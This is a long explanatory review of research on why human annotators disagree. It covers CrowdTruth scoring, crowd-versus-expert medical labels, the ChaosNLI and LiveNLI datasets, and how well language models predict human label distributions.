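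*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan, 2021) gives an example with 20 workers. If 19 choose one label and one chooses another, CrowdTruth penalizes the lone worker heavily, because the high agreement suggests that the item is clear. If the workers are spread evenly over ten labels, it penalizes each of them only slightly.

The difference can be large under these formulas. Suppose 20 workers label ten sentences, one label each, and all agree on five of them. If they spread evenly over ten labels on the other five, every worker scores about 0.91. If instead 19 workers agree on those other five and one differs from them each time, the 19 score about 0.99 and the dissenter about 0.26. Even if three workers share the minority reading, each scores only about 0.32. Version 1.0 might not penalize these three, because they agree with each other, but it has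 no such protection for a lone dissenter.

The allowance for unclear sentences therefore protects a dissenter only where many others also disagree. Like Dawid and Skene's model, CrowdTruth still marks down both a careful reader whose colleagues all make the same mistake and anyone with an unusual but defensible reading.

It is reasonable to check someone's work when their worker score is low, and the 2015 article reports that the worker measures are more than 90% effective in identifying low-quality workers. Removing everyone with a low score is riskier if the aim is to preserve the range of opinion. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tests CrowdTruth and other ways of discounting careless raters on fairly subjective tasks, and concludes that spam filtering distorts label distributions.

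### How many workers are enough?

Aroyo and Welty asked 10, 20 and 30 workers to label the same 30 sentences using a set of 16 relations. The relative popularity of the relations was about the same with 20 workers as with 30, but different with 10. In further tests, the pattern settled at 15 workers, and adding more, up to 50, made no difference. They expect the number of workers needed to vary with the domain.

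However, these patterns combine 450 judgments, from 15 workers on each of 30 sentences, so they can be steady even when the counts for a single sentence are rough. If half of all possible workers would choose "treats" for a sentence, the share in a sample of 15 would have a standard error of 13 percentage points and would often fall anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Fifteen workers are enough to separate the first typhus sentence from the second, but not to rank sentences of middling clarity.

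In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) measured how much each sentence's vector changed when one more worker was added, and found that the vectors were stable at ten workers. Some of that stability is arithmetic, since an eleventh worker's votes can't change the total from ten very much. More convincingly, the accuracy of the labels did not improve significantly beyond ten workers.

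### Are experts better?

The best-known figure from this research is that two medical experts agreed on only 30% of sentences. It comes from pilot runs in 2013, on batches of 10 or 20 sentences, with a label set that included pairs such as "treats" and "treated by" and weak forms such as "may treat". Most of the disagreement was between these near-duplicate labels. Aroyo and Welty later removed the inverse and weak forms because they were confusing, so the 30% reflects the labels at least as much as the experts or the sentences.

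The main comparison used 90 sentences from Wikipedia's medical articles. Fifteen crowd workers labelled each sentence, and two experts did the same task. Two other experts then judged which of the twelve relations were reasonable readings of each sentence. A group was right about a relation if the judges accepted it and at least one member of the group had chosen it, or if the judges rejected it and nobody had. For example, one sentence describes methylergometrine as a drug for preventing or controlling bleeding. The crowd gave "treats" eight votes and "prevents" five, and the judges accepted both. The crowd was wrong about four relations that had one or two votes each but that the judges rejected, and about "associated with", which the judges accepted but no worker had chosen.

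| | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over twelve relations | .81 | .79 |
| "Associated with" alone | .87 | .31 |
| Average without "associated with" | .80 | .84 |
| Most popular relation is the best reading | .74 | 1.00 |
| Relations in the right order of popularity | .73 | .98 |

The 2013 paper calls the experts' overall accuracy "much lower", but the gap is two points and comes from a single relation, "associated with". That relation is so broad that it overlaps with most of the others, and the experts seldom added it. Without it, the experts are ahead. They also chose the best reading for every sentence, while the crowd did so for about three-quarters of them. The measure compares 15 people in the crowd with two experts. A larger group is more likely to cover every reasonable reading but also more likely to cast a stray vote, so it isn't obvious which side the difference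 in size favours.

These results are good evidence that enough untrained workers together can do useful medical annotation, and that a crowd records secondary readings that experts leave out. They are weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because the experts' labels were clearly better for anyone who needs a single answer per sentence.

Experts' characteristic mistake was to mark a relation that they knew existed but the sentence did not state. For example, one sentence mentions the first physician to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, without saying what the relationship was. Experts marked it "causes" because they knew that hemophilia causes this joint disease, while the crowd marked no relation. Aroyo and Welty count the experts as wrong, which is correct if the goal is to train software to recognise how sentences express relations. But the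 experts may have been judging what relation the sentence is about, while the crowd was judging what it states. The label sheet doesn't distinguish these two judgments, and a difference of this kind is not evidence that either group is less competent.

Crowd workers' own typical error was to notice a relation in the sentence but miss that it held between terms other than the marked ones. In one sentence, *Streptococcus agalactiae* causes pneumonia in newborn babies, but the marked "pneumonia" belongs to an earlier clause about a different bacterium. Twelve of 15 workers chose "causes". The judges called this wrong, though Aroyo and Welty concede that it could be a reasonable reading.

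### Crowd scores as training data

Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty tested whether CrowdTruth scores make better training data. They trained the same classifier on different sets of labels for 975 sentences from medical abstracts in PubMed. For the expert labels, one third-year medical student who had just taken the US licensing examination labeled each sentence. For the crowd labels, each sentence had 15 workers before the researchers removed spammers. Relations that scored at least 0.5 became positive examples, weighted by their scores. The rest became negative examples, with more weight given to lower scores.

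The results below are for precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right), recall (the share of true cases it finds) and F1, which combines the two.

| Relation | Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | CrowdTruth scores | .565 | .743 | .642 |
| Cause | One student | .672 | .604 | .638 |
| Cause | One crowd worker | .495 | .473 | .483 |
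| Treat | CrowdTruth scores | .823 | .891 | .854 |
| Treat | One student | .834 | .833 | .832 |
| Treat | One crowd worker | .774 | .856 | .811 |

The difference in F1 for "treat" is not statistically significant. For "cause", the paper reports a significant advantage for the crowd (p = 0.016), but the F1 scores are nearly equal. The classifier trained on crowd scores finds more true cases than the one trained on the students' labels, but it also produces more false positives. Based on precision and recall, it makes about 83 mistakes for every 100 sentences that express "cause", compared with about 69 for the student-trained classifier. The significance test compares the numbers of right and wrong classifications, so the significant result seems, if anything, to favour the students.

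The crowd cost $0.66 per sentence against the experts' $2.00, which is one-third as much, not two-thirds as the paper states. Matching the students at that price is a real achievement. But it took many workers, and on "cause" a single student was a far better source of training data than a single crowd worker.

The two groups also had different tasks. Crowd workers chose from 14 options, while students saw one proposed relation and answered yes or no. Aroyo and Welty had avoided the yes-or-no format for the crowd because it had biased experts towards the proposed relation, even when the sentence didn't express it. The same bias may explain some of the cases where students seemed to read too much into sentences.

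The test labels raise another problem. The researchers treated a label as correct when the crowd and the student agreed on it. They decided the remaining cases themselves and removed 47 that they could not settle. They acknowledge that this put their method at a disadvantage, since they built it for ambiguous sentences. The removal also leaves little evidence about whether the scores are right on the most ambiguous sentences. The experiment does show that graded crowd labels work about as well as one expert's when the answer is fairly clear.

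### Does the advantage come from the method?

CrowdTruth differs from majority voting in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible for any gain. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on four tasks: medical relations, events in tweets, events in news sentences, and keywords for sounds. CrowdTruth had the higher F1 on all four. On the medical task, it scored .908, compared with .895 for one expert's labels and .847 for the majority vote. Its lead over majority voting was much larger on the two tasks with open-ended answers. For sounds, the scores were .843 and .258, since people seldom choose the same word to describe the same noise. For example, one listener wrote "balloon popping" where another wrote "gunshot".

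The two methods also used different cut-offs. Majority voting normally accepted a label only if at least half the workers chose it, while CrowdTruth used whichever cut-off gave the best F1, from 0.05 for events in news to 0.6 for medical relations. A label can score 0.6 without a majority. In sentence 745, for instance, "causes" passes with a third of the votes. In a 2017 review of the paper for the *Semantic Web* journal, Gerhard Wohlgenannt expected that lowering the majority threshold, perhaps to 30%, would give results of similar quality. An anonymous reviewer of the next version objected that the best cut-off can only be found by comparing the scores with known answers, which a new project won't have. The case for keeping minority labels still stands, but these points suggest that much of the gain could come from a lower threshold rather than from the cosine scores.

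The comparison between CrowdTruth and majority voting also depends on which answers count as correct. Here too, one of the researchers decided the correct answer when the crowd and the expert disagreed. When the team used the experts' labels as the correct answers on the medical task, majority voting did essentially as well as CrowdTruth. CrowdTruth still did better than majority voting on the two open-ended tasks with expert labels.

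McCluskey and colleagues tested CrowdTruth 2.0 in a simulation where every item had one true label and workers made random mistakes. With less accurate workers, CrowdTruth was significantly better than majority voting in 55 of 420 settings (13%), and an implementation of Dawid and Skene's method was better in 59. With three workers, CrowdTruth and majority voting gave identical results. These results give little reason to prefer CrowdTruth when items have one answer and errors are random. The simulation contained no ambiguous items, so it did not test how well CrowdTruth represents ambiguity.

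### Is truth relative?

Aroyo and Welty conclude from their data that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. Their experiments don't require this conclusion, and in places they conflict with it. If consensus made a label true, the twelve workers who misread the pneumonia sentence would have been right. The accuracy figures for the crowd and the experts, and the claim that experts were mistaken about hemophilia, also depend on judges who could tell reasonable readings from unreasonable ones without counting votes.

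The evidence better supports a more modest view. Some sentences have several reasonable readings, and the label distribution helps to identify those sentences, but a reading's popularity doesn't settle whether it is defensible. Annotators' votes can't change whether antibiotics cure typhus, but the reactions of competent readers are some of the best evidence of whether the sentence about DDT means that they do, because that is a question about language.

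## Does disagreement persist with more raters, stricter checks and more context?

If raters disagree mainly because they make mistakes, a better procedure should reduce disagreement. Screening should remove careless workers, extra context should clarify what a short sentence leaves unclear, and most raters in a large group should choose the same answer. Two studies of natural language inference tested these expectations, one with 50 raters per item and the other with 100.

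### Fifty raters and a slider

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers rated each pair with a slider instead of choosing one of three labels. The slider ran from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely not true) to 50 (definitely true), with 0 for a hypothesis that the premise neither supports nor rules out, but the workers did not see these numbers. The researchers kept the instructions short because they wanted to know what people infer without detailed guidance.

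Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other workers' ratings, and 37 who had given too few usable ratings. They also dropped pairs with fewer than 15 remaining ratings, leaving 496 pairs with a mean of 39 ratings each. Some people push a slider to its ends and others stay near the middle, so the researchers rescaled each worker's ratings in each batch to have the same average and spread.

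Their test is based on the shape of the ratings for each pair. If a pair has one true position on the scale, say 30, many small, unrelated errors will spread the ratings around it in a bell curve, or Gaussian, with its peak near 30. A harder pair gives a wider curve, but still one peak. If half the raters read the sentence in a way that puts the answer near 40 and half in a way that puts it near 0, the ratings will have two peaks, and hardly anyone will have chosen the average of 20.

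For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single Gaussian, and the other was a weighted mixture of one or more Gaussians. A mixture can always fit the ratings it was built from at least as well as a single Gaussian, so a fair comparison uses the probability each model assigns to the ten ratings set aside. If the extra peaks only reflected who happened to take part, they would make the mixture's predictions worse.

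The two models did equally well on most pairs, so one peak was enough for those. When they differed, the mixture usually did better. In 20% of the pairs, or about 100, the mixture had a second component that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Third components of any size were rare. In one of the two-peaked pairs, the answer depends on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, on whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

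So the study supports the error view for most pairs and contradicts it for a substantial minority. The 20% figure is approximate. It may be too high because ratings of a nearly certain hypothesis pile up at the end of the slider and trail off in only one direction. Two Gaussians can fit such a skewed distribution better than one, even if everyone read the sentence the same way. The figure could also be too low, because a reading shared by a tenth of raters would contribute only about three of the 29 ratings typically available for fitting, and the mixture could easily miss it.

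### Does more context help?

It seems that a little more information would resolve many NLI disagreements. For example, two raters might disagree about whether two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, refer to the same boat. They would agree if they could read the rest of the news report.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski varied how much context raters saw, using sentences from Wikipedia. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word in a sentence with a related word, such as its opposite or a more general term. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole original paragraph as the premise.

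| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Advantage of the mixture on unseen ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Disagreement went up with more context. In one example, raters who saw the words alone mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". When they read about boating on a particular canal, a large group moved towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people use the same default meanings when they see single words, while a paragraph gives them more material to draw their own conclusions from.

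A paragraph is also more work to read, and tired or hurried raters make more mistakes. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that random mistakes should spread the ratings out without creating new peaks, so the mixture's growing advantage is better evidence of real differences in interpretation. Their argument holds from words to sentences, where both measures rose. But from sentences to paragraphs, the variance rose by a third while the mixture's advantage barely changed, so by their own reasoning, mental load could explain that increase in variance.

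The paragraphs also came straight from Wikipedia, and nobody chose them to answer the question that divided the raters. The experiment therefore shows that more text doesn't reliably reduce disagreement, but text that answers the question, such as a sentence saying that both reports describe the same boat, might still reduce it.

In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) replaced the text with a picture. SNLI's premises are captions of photographs, so the same five people could judge each hypothesis first against the caption and later against the photograph. The researchers used 225 pairs that SNLI had labelled neutral, where a photograph is most likely to supply a missing fact. The average entropy of the labels was 0.47 bits with captions and 0.54 bits with photographs, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85.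 On another 27, all five raters agreed both times but switched to a different label, so the photographs did give them relevant information.

A photograph can lead raters to agree on whether a woman is wearing a fairy costume but to start disagreeing about whether she looks happy. Some of the changes in judgment may also reflect inconsistent raters, since no comparison group judged the captions twice. With that reservation, the result agrees with the Wikipedia experiment. In both, context resolved some disagreements and created others, and it did not reduce the total.

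### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, went back to the usual three labels and doubled the number of raters. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About a third of the items come from SNLI, a third from MultiNLI, and the rest from abductive NLI, in which the rater reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks the more likely of two events in between.

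The SNLI and MultiNLI items are not typical. Nie and colleagues took only those on which exactly three of the five original raters had chosen the winning label. This makes the dataset good for studying disagreement and useless for estimating how common it is. (The abductive items are that dataset's whole development set, without any such selection.)

The researchers could not use agreement to check their raters, since disagreement was what they wanted to measure. Instead, they collected 50 labels each for a separate pool of items and kept those on which more than 95% of workers agreed. They used these clear items to screen raters in three stages:

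- A new worker had to get five easy items right. On the NLI task, 39.9% failed.
- Next came 10 to 12 practice items. Anyone who got fewer than 75% right had to stop.
- During the real work, about one item in ten was secretly a clear one. Workers who fell below 75% on these, or missed four in a row, were blocked.

Whenever workers got a clear item wrong, they saw the correct label and a reminder to concentrate. The second and third stages together removed another 14.1% of workers on the NLI task. Those who remained averaged about 92% accuracy on the clear items, which Nie and colleagues say is comparable to a majority vote of five ordinary workers.

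Stricter checks and more raters changed many of the gold labels:

| | Abductive NLI | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,532 | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Majority label changed | 10.64% | 24.97% | 31.77% |
| Changes as a share of the full development set | 10.64% | 3.78% | 5.08% |

Some of the old disagreements disappeared with more raters. One SNLI item describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. Of the original five raters, three chose entailment and two chose neutral. In the larger crowd, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment. The old gold label, entailment, was an accident of the small sample, and the error view is right that more votes fix this kind of mistake.

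On other items, the raters remained split. In one, the premise is that a person is gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety". The original raters voted 3–2 for entailment, and the hundred new ones split 50–50 between entailment and neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, count 604 ChaosNLI items on which the most popular label received fewer than 60 of the 100 votes. In the same set, fewer than 300 items had a label with more than 80 votes.

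### Would another hundred people split the same way?

Nie and colleagues recruited a second, entirely separate group and collected another 100 labels for 200 items from each source. To compare the two groups, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical label distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

Here p and q are the two distributions, m is their average, and KL(p‖m) = Σ p log(p/m) measures how far p is from m. The average distance between the groups was 0.042 for abductive NLI, 0.061 for SNLI and 0.070 for MultiNLI.

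These distances are no larger than you would expect if both groups had been drawn from the same population. Chance alone produces an average distance of roughly 0.06 to 0.08 between two such samples of 100 people when they choose among three labels, and about 0.04 to 0.05 when they choose between two, as in abductive NLI.

Their majority labels also matched on 97% of the abductive items, 94% of SNLI and 86% of MultiNLI. The lower MultiNLI figure means that even a vote among 100 people can produce a different label when repeated.

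The agreement between the groups holds for one way of running the task. The second group's majority matched the original gold labels on only 77.5% of the SNLI items and 66% of the MultiNLI items. Much of that gap arises because each item had only five original labels and was selected because those labels were closely split. But chance would move labels in all directions, and on MultiNLI they mostly moved one way. Items with an entailment majority rose from 513 to 741, while those with a neutral majority fell from 721 to 583. Something about the instructions, the workers or the screening must have made the new crowd readier to accept a hypothesis. On SNLI, a crowd assembled the same way moved majorities towards neutral, so the method doesn't make raters more lenient in general. A label distribution describes how a particular population responds to a particular task, and it can be very stable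 without being a fixed property of the sentence pair.

### How much of the disagreement could be slips?

The screened raters still got about 8% of the clear items wrong. That gives a rough noise floor, meaning the amount of disagreement that slips alone would cause. If 92% of raters give the right label and the other 8% all make the same mistake, the entropy is

0.92 × log₂(1/0.92) + 0.08 × log₂(1/0.08) ≈ 0.40 bits

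If the mistakes are divided evenly between the two wrong labels, the entropy is about 0.48 bits. If raters make many mistakes on some clear items and none on others, the average is lower than either figure. This estimate fits well with a pilot in which Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items that the five original raters had labeled unanimously. The average entropy was 0.31 bits.

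The average entropy for ChaosNLI's SNLI items is 0.80 bits, about twice the estimated floor. For slips alone to produce 0.80 bits, raters would have to be wrong 24% of the time if they all chose the same wrong label, or 16% of the time if their mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong labels. These rates are two to three times the error rate on the clear items.

This is good evidence that slips don't explain all the disagreement, but it is not conclusive. Nie and colleagues measured accuracy on items that nearly everyone gets right, and people surely make more mistakes on hard ones. An error rate of 16% or even 24% on a long, awkward sentence pair is believable. The screening rules would also have allowed it, since they required only 75% accuracy.

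The items with the most even splits are therefore stronger evidence than the average. If slips explained the split on the parachute item, half of a screened and attentive crowd would have misread two short sentences, which is no better than guessing. It seems much more likely that some raters thought a parachute implies a safe landing and others wanted the premise to state it.

Subtracting the floor from the total does not show that half of the 0.80 bits is real variation, because entropies do not add up in this way. If an item truly divides people 50–50 and 8% of each side slips into the other label, the result is still 50–50 and the entropy is still 1 bit, so the slips can't be detected from the distribution. Identifying which individual labels are errors takes evidence about why raters chose them. VariErr, a later project covered in a following section, collected such evidence for 500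 of the MultiNLI items.

### Reproducible mistakes

The close match between separate crowds rules out the explanation that each rater's errors are random and unrelated to the item. It doesn't show that all the competing labels are defensible. If 60% of people get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong and 40% solve it, the next hundred people will also split about 60–40, and the most popular answer will still be wrong.

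Psychologists have documented many mistakes of this kind. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) reports that people who draw wrong conclusions from pairs of premises tend to draw the same ones. One such conclusion is that no artists are chemists, given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. People also judge arguments partly by whether the content is believable. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), participants were substantially better at judging whether a syllogism was valid when its content supported the logic.

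ChaosNLI may also contain shared mistakes. In an example from the dataset's page, *Chaos NLI* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), the premise says that duty-free shops price their goods in US dollars and that duty-free goods must always be paid for in foreign currency. The hypothesis is that you can pay in US dollars. Of the 100 raters, 51 chose entailment, 46 contradiction and 3 neutral. The passage reads like a travel guide to a country outside the US. If it is, the dollar is a foreign currency there and entailment is correct. The 46 raters who chose contradiction probably took "foreign" to mean "not American". This looks more like a common misreading than a second valid interpretation, although the premise arguably should have named the country.

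It is hard to say how much of the disagreement in ChaosNLI comes from shared mistakes. The syllogism results may exaggerate the problem, since people in the same 2022 study were highly accurate on simple NLI items, where the content made little difference. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) found that formal features, such as the words "not", "most" and "only", explain only a few percent of the variation in entropy across the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI items. A hurried reader can miss how these words change what follows from a sentence, but such mistakes are therefore not the main source of disagreement in this dataset. The test would not detect misreadings like the one about foreign currency.

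### Are people torn, or do they differ?

A 50–50 split can arise because half the raters are sure of entailment and half are sure of neutral, or because all of them find the item a toss-up and choose more or less at random. Both crowds produce the same label distribution, and a second crowd of either type would reproduce it. ChaosNLI cannot distinguish the two cases because each rater had to pick one label, and the instructions told anyone who felt uncertain to "just choose the best category".

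In the first crowd, people understand the sentences differently. People in the second may understand them the same way and agree that the evidence is inconclusive, in which case the task format has made a shared judgment look like disagreement. Retesting the same people would help tell the crowds apart, because confident raters should mostly repeat their answers while torn ones should often switch. Neither Pavlick and Kwiatkowski nor Nie and colleagues report a retest.

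The slider provides some evidence. A person torn between neutral and entailment can leave it halfway between them, so a crowd of torn people should produce one peak in the middle. The pairs with two peaks are therefore more likely to be cases where people lean different ways. (The slider is less helpful for someone torn between entailment and contradiction, since halfway between those is 0, which also means neutral.)

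Riedler and colleagues had raters report their confidence in each label from 1 to 6. Confidence averaged 5.39 when all five raters agreed on a caption item and 4.67 when they split 3–2. Raters were somewhat less sure on the divided items, so being torn explains part of the disagreement. But they were still fairly confident on average, which suggests that many of them had settled on different answers. The study had only 39 such caption items, and confidence ratings measure how sure people feel rather than whether they have a good reason.

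These raters' explanations show that the reverse also happens, with different reasoning behind the same label. For items where disagreement changed between caption and photograph, the researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations. In 157 pairs, the rater kept the same label but gave a different reason for it. Raters who agree on a label may therefore have different reasons for choosing it.

### Can language models predict the split?

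If disagreement depends on the content of the items, a model should be able to learn which items divide people and how. The first attempts had poor results. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, a leading language model in 2019, which assigns a probability to each label. They looked only at items where BERT had picked the majority label, and its probabilities still poorly matched the spread of human answers.

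Nie and colleagues found similar results in 2020 with nine models. On SNLI, the closest model had an average distance of 0.22 from the human distribution, compared with 0.06 between two groups of people. On MultiNLI, no model did better than assigning one-third to each label. The models' accuracy also fell as human agreement fell, from about 0.9 on the fifth of NLI items where people agreed most to about 0.5 on the fifth where they agreed least.

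These scores are now out of date, and the drop in accuracy on divided items was never good evidence that the models misunderstood those items. When people split 50/30/20 on an item, a typical human rater also matches the majority label only half the time, so the gold label is a poor test of both humans and models.

The same pattern persists with current models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with individual human coders on texts from earlier studies. In the studies with more reliable coding, agreement between model and human averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that people disagreed on. Most of the models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on the disputed texts.

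Training on a single gold label can make a model worse at predicting disagreement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on ChaosNLI in different ways:

| Training | Distance from human distribution | Accuracy on majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority labels | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Full label distributions | 0.181 | 76.8% |

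Training on majority labels improved accuracy but made the model put too much weight on one answer. Training on the distributions improved both measures. So for this model, the minority votes contained information that helped it predict even the majority label.

Wu and colleagues credit part of the gain to a reward that counts for more on items with higher entropy:

reward = (entropy of the human labels, scaled to run from 0 to 1) × (1 − JSD)

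However, their training algorithm then standardises the rewards for all the model's answers to the same item. The entropy factor is the same for each of those answers, so it almost entirely cancels out. The distance was 0.192 without the factor and 0.181 with it, a small improvement that may just be variation between training runs. Most of the benefit comes from the distributions themselves.

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning determines which answer comes first, but has little effect on how the model divides the remaining probability. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasoning helps models consider several readings, using ChaosNLI and seven open models. Each model was given reasoning that another had written. On the MultiNLI items, the reasoning text accounted for 99%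 of the variation in accuracy, but for only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. Which model received the text accounted for 83% of the variation in that distance.

The distances in this paper, from 0.072 to 0.083 on MultiNLI after reasoning, are not comparable to the 0.070 between two human groups, although the numbers are close. Chen and colleagues convert the models' scores into probabilities in an unusual way. They also define the distance with a square root, but the reported values look as if it was left out. If so, a guess that gives every label equal probability would have a distance of at least 0.09, and the models are only a little better than that.

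Training models to reason can also make them worse at predicting human disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, with ordinary chat models of the same size. On items that divided people strongly, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Ordinary chat models usually did better when asked to think step by step. A plausible explanation is that training on problems with one right answer makes a model favour a single answer even where people disagree. Asking a model what share of people would choose a label worked much better than sampling its own answer ten times.

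Models seem to come closer to human label distributions as they grow, but remain much further away than two groups of people are from each other, according to a 2024 finding by Madaan and colleagues quoted in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025). The ChaosNLI results from 2026 are for open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the strongest current systems would do.

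Wu and colleagues' result supports the view that disagreement in ChaosNLI has a pattern, because a model cannot learn to predict purely random disagreement. But a model can learn a common mistake as easily as a valid reading. On the item about the duty-free shops, training on the distribution of raters' labels rewards the model for giving contradiction a probability of 46%, whether or not the 46 raters who chose that label misread the premise.

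## Where does valid variation come from?

Some items and instructions are ambiguous, with more than one defensible reading. Most people can see each reading once someone points it out. Disagreement that comes from differences in standpoint can persist even then, because two raters may understand an item the same way and still judge it by different standards. Research on NLI has mostly dealt with ambiguity, while research on hate speech and chatbot safety has dealt more with standpoint.

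### Reasons in the sentence, the guidelines and the rater

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe looked for the causes of disagreement by individually examining 450 ChaosNLI items, plus 60 MultiNLI items on which no label had won a majority of the original five votes. They sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped into three classes that follow Aroyo and Welty's triangle. The table gives two examples from each class, some shortened, with the number of ChaosNLI raters who chose entailment (E), neutral (N) and contradiction (C).

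| Class | Premise | Hypothesis | E / N / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | Someone says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. | Sir James thinks it's absurd. | 63 / 35 / 2 |
| Sentence meaning | Technological advances generally come in waves. | Advances in electronics come in waves. | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| Guidelines | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. | Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister. | 24 / 45 / 31 |
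| Guidelines | Where is art? | What is the place of virtue? | 1 / 59 / 40 |
| Rater behaviour | 58 percent of the company's beds lie empty. | 58% of its beds are empty, said the report. | 97 / 3 / 0 |
| Rater behaviour | In the mouths of the white townsfolk, it sounds convincing. | The white townsfolk think it sounds convincing. | 68 / 27 / 5 |

When Sir James nods, some raters infer that he agrees, since a nod usually signals agreement, while others want the text to state it. Vague words also cause disagreement. In another item, a venue is "not large enough" but once squeezed in about forty thousand people, and raters disagreed about whether it "doesn't hold many people".

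Guidelines cause disagreement when they leave out a rule that raters need. Some NLI items consist of two questions, but the usual instructions don't specify what would make one question contradict another, so the raters who split 59–40 over art and virtue had no definition to apply. For the Mughal item, as for the boats, the missing rule is whether to assume that both sentences refer to the same thing. If both are about the same Prime Minister, then Jahangir's father-in-law held the post and the hypothesis is a contradiction. If both men could have held it at different times, the answer is neutral. A single label distribution can also contain mistakes alongside two valid readings. Here, 24 raters chose entailment, which neither reading supports, perhaps because they took "who served" to refer to the husband.

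In the third class, raters tend to overlook small additions to a hypothesis and to choose entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. The premise about the beds mentions no report, so by strict logic the three raters who chose neutral were right and the other 97 were wrong, though the 97 were sensible by the standards of ordinary conversation. But raters don't accept every addition. Only seven accepted a hypothesis that added "all year round" to a sentence about hiring windsurfing equipment.

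An item can have more than one category, and the 450 ChaosNLI items have 508 category assignments in total. About 68% of these concern the meaning of the sentences, 20% the guidelines and 12% rater behaviour. The categories are potential reasons for disagreement. Raters sometimes agree anyway, since a linguist can find an ambiguity that hardly any reader notices. At least 80 of the 100 raters chose the same label on 18% of the items with an unclear word and on 13% of those that require a guess about what is likely.

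Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the split over Sir James may come from raters who are all unsure what his nod means. If so, the 63% for entailment is a rough estimate of how likely he is to agree. On the Mughal item, by contrast, the shares depend on how many raters adopted each reading.

### What raters gave as their reasons

The taxonomy has a weakness, since two linguists had to guess what the raters were thinking. The linguists were consistent with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69), but they could both have guessed wrong. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, therefore asked raters to explain their labels. They took 110 items from the earlier study and added 12 on which all five original raters had agreed. Forty-eight native speakers of English labelled the items, and each item received at least ten responses.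 Raters could choose several labels for an item and had to explain their choice in at least ten words. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, contains 1,415 explanations.

In LiveNLI, raters disagreed even on the 12 items that the original raters had labeled unanimously. In one item, the premise is that the original wax models of some river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five original raters chose neutral. In LiveNLI, neutral received 73% and entailment 23%, and one rater argued that a museum could hardly stay open for long without thousands of visitors. Part of the change may come from LiveNLI's task, which asked whether the statement was "most likely" true and let raters tick more than one answer.

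The raters' explanations fell into much the same categories as the linguists had proposed, but often not on the same items. Alpha between the two sets of categories was only 0.30, partly because Jiang and colleagues changed the list. They dropped both categories of rater behaviour and added one called the question under discussion, meaning the question that a rater takes the hypothesis to answer. It applied to 28 of the 122 items. In one of them, the hypothesis is that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some raters judged whether he has a large following, and others judged whether his stance is the reason for it. The explanations suggest that some raters who might look careless for ignoring half of a sentence had made a reasonable choice about which half mattered.

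On about 13% of the items, raters gave the same label for different reasons. In one example, the premise is that the speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One rater chose contradiction because the speaker is sick of winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. The first assumed that both sentences refer to one season, and the second didn't. The same difference produces disagreement about the boats, but here both raters chose the same label, so neither kappa nor entropy could detect it.

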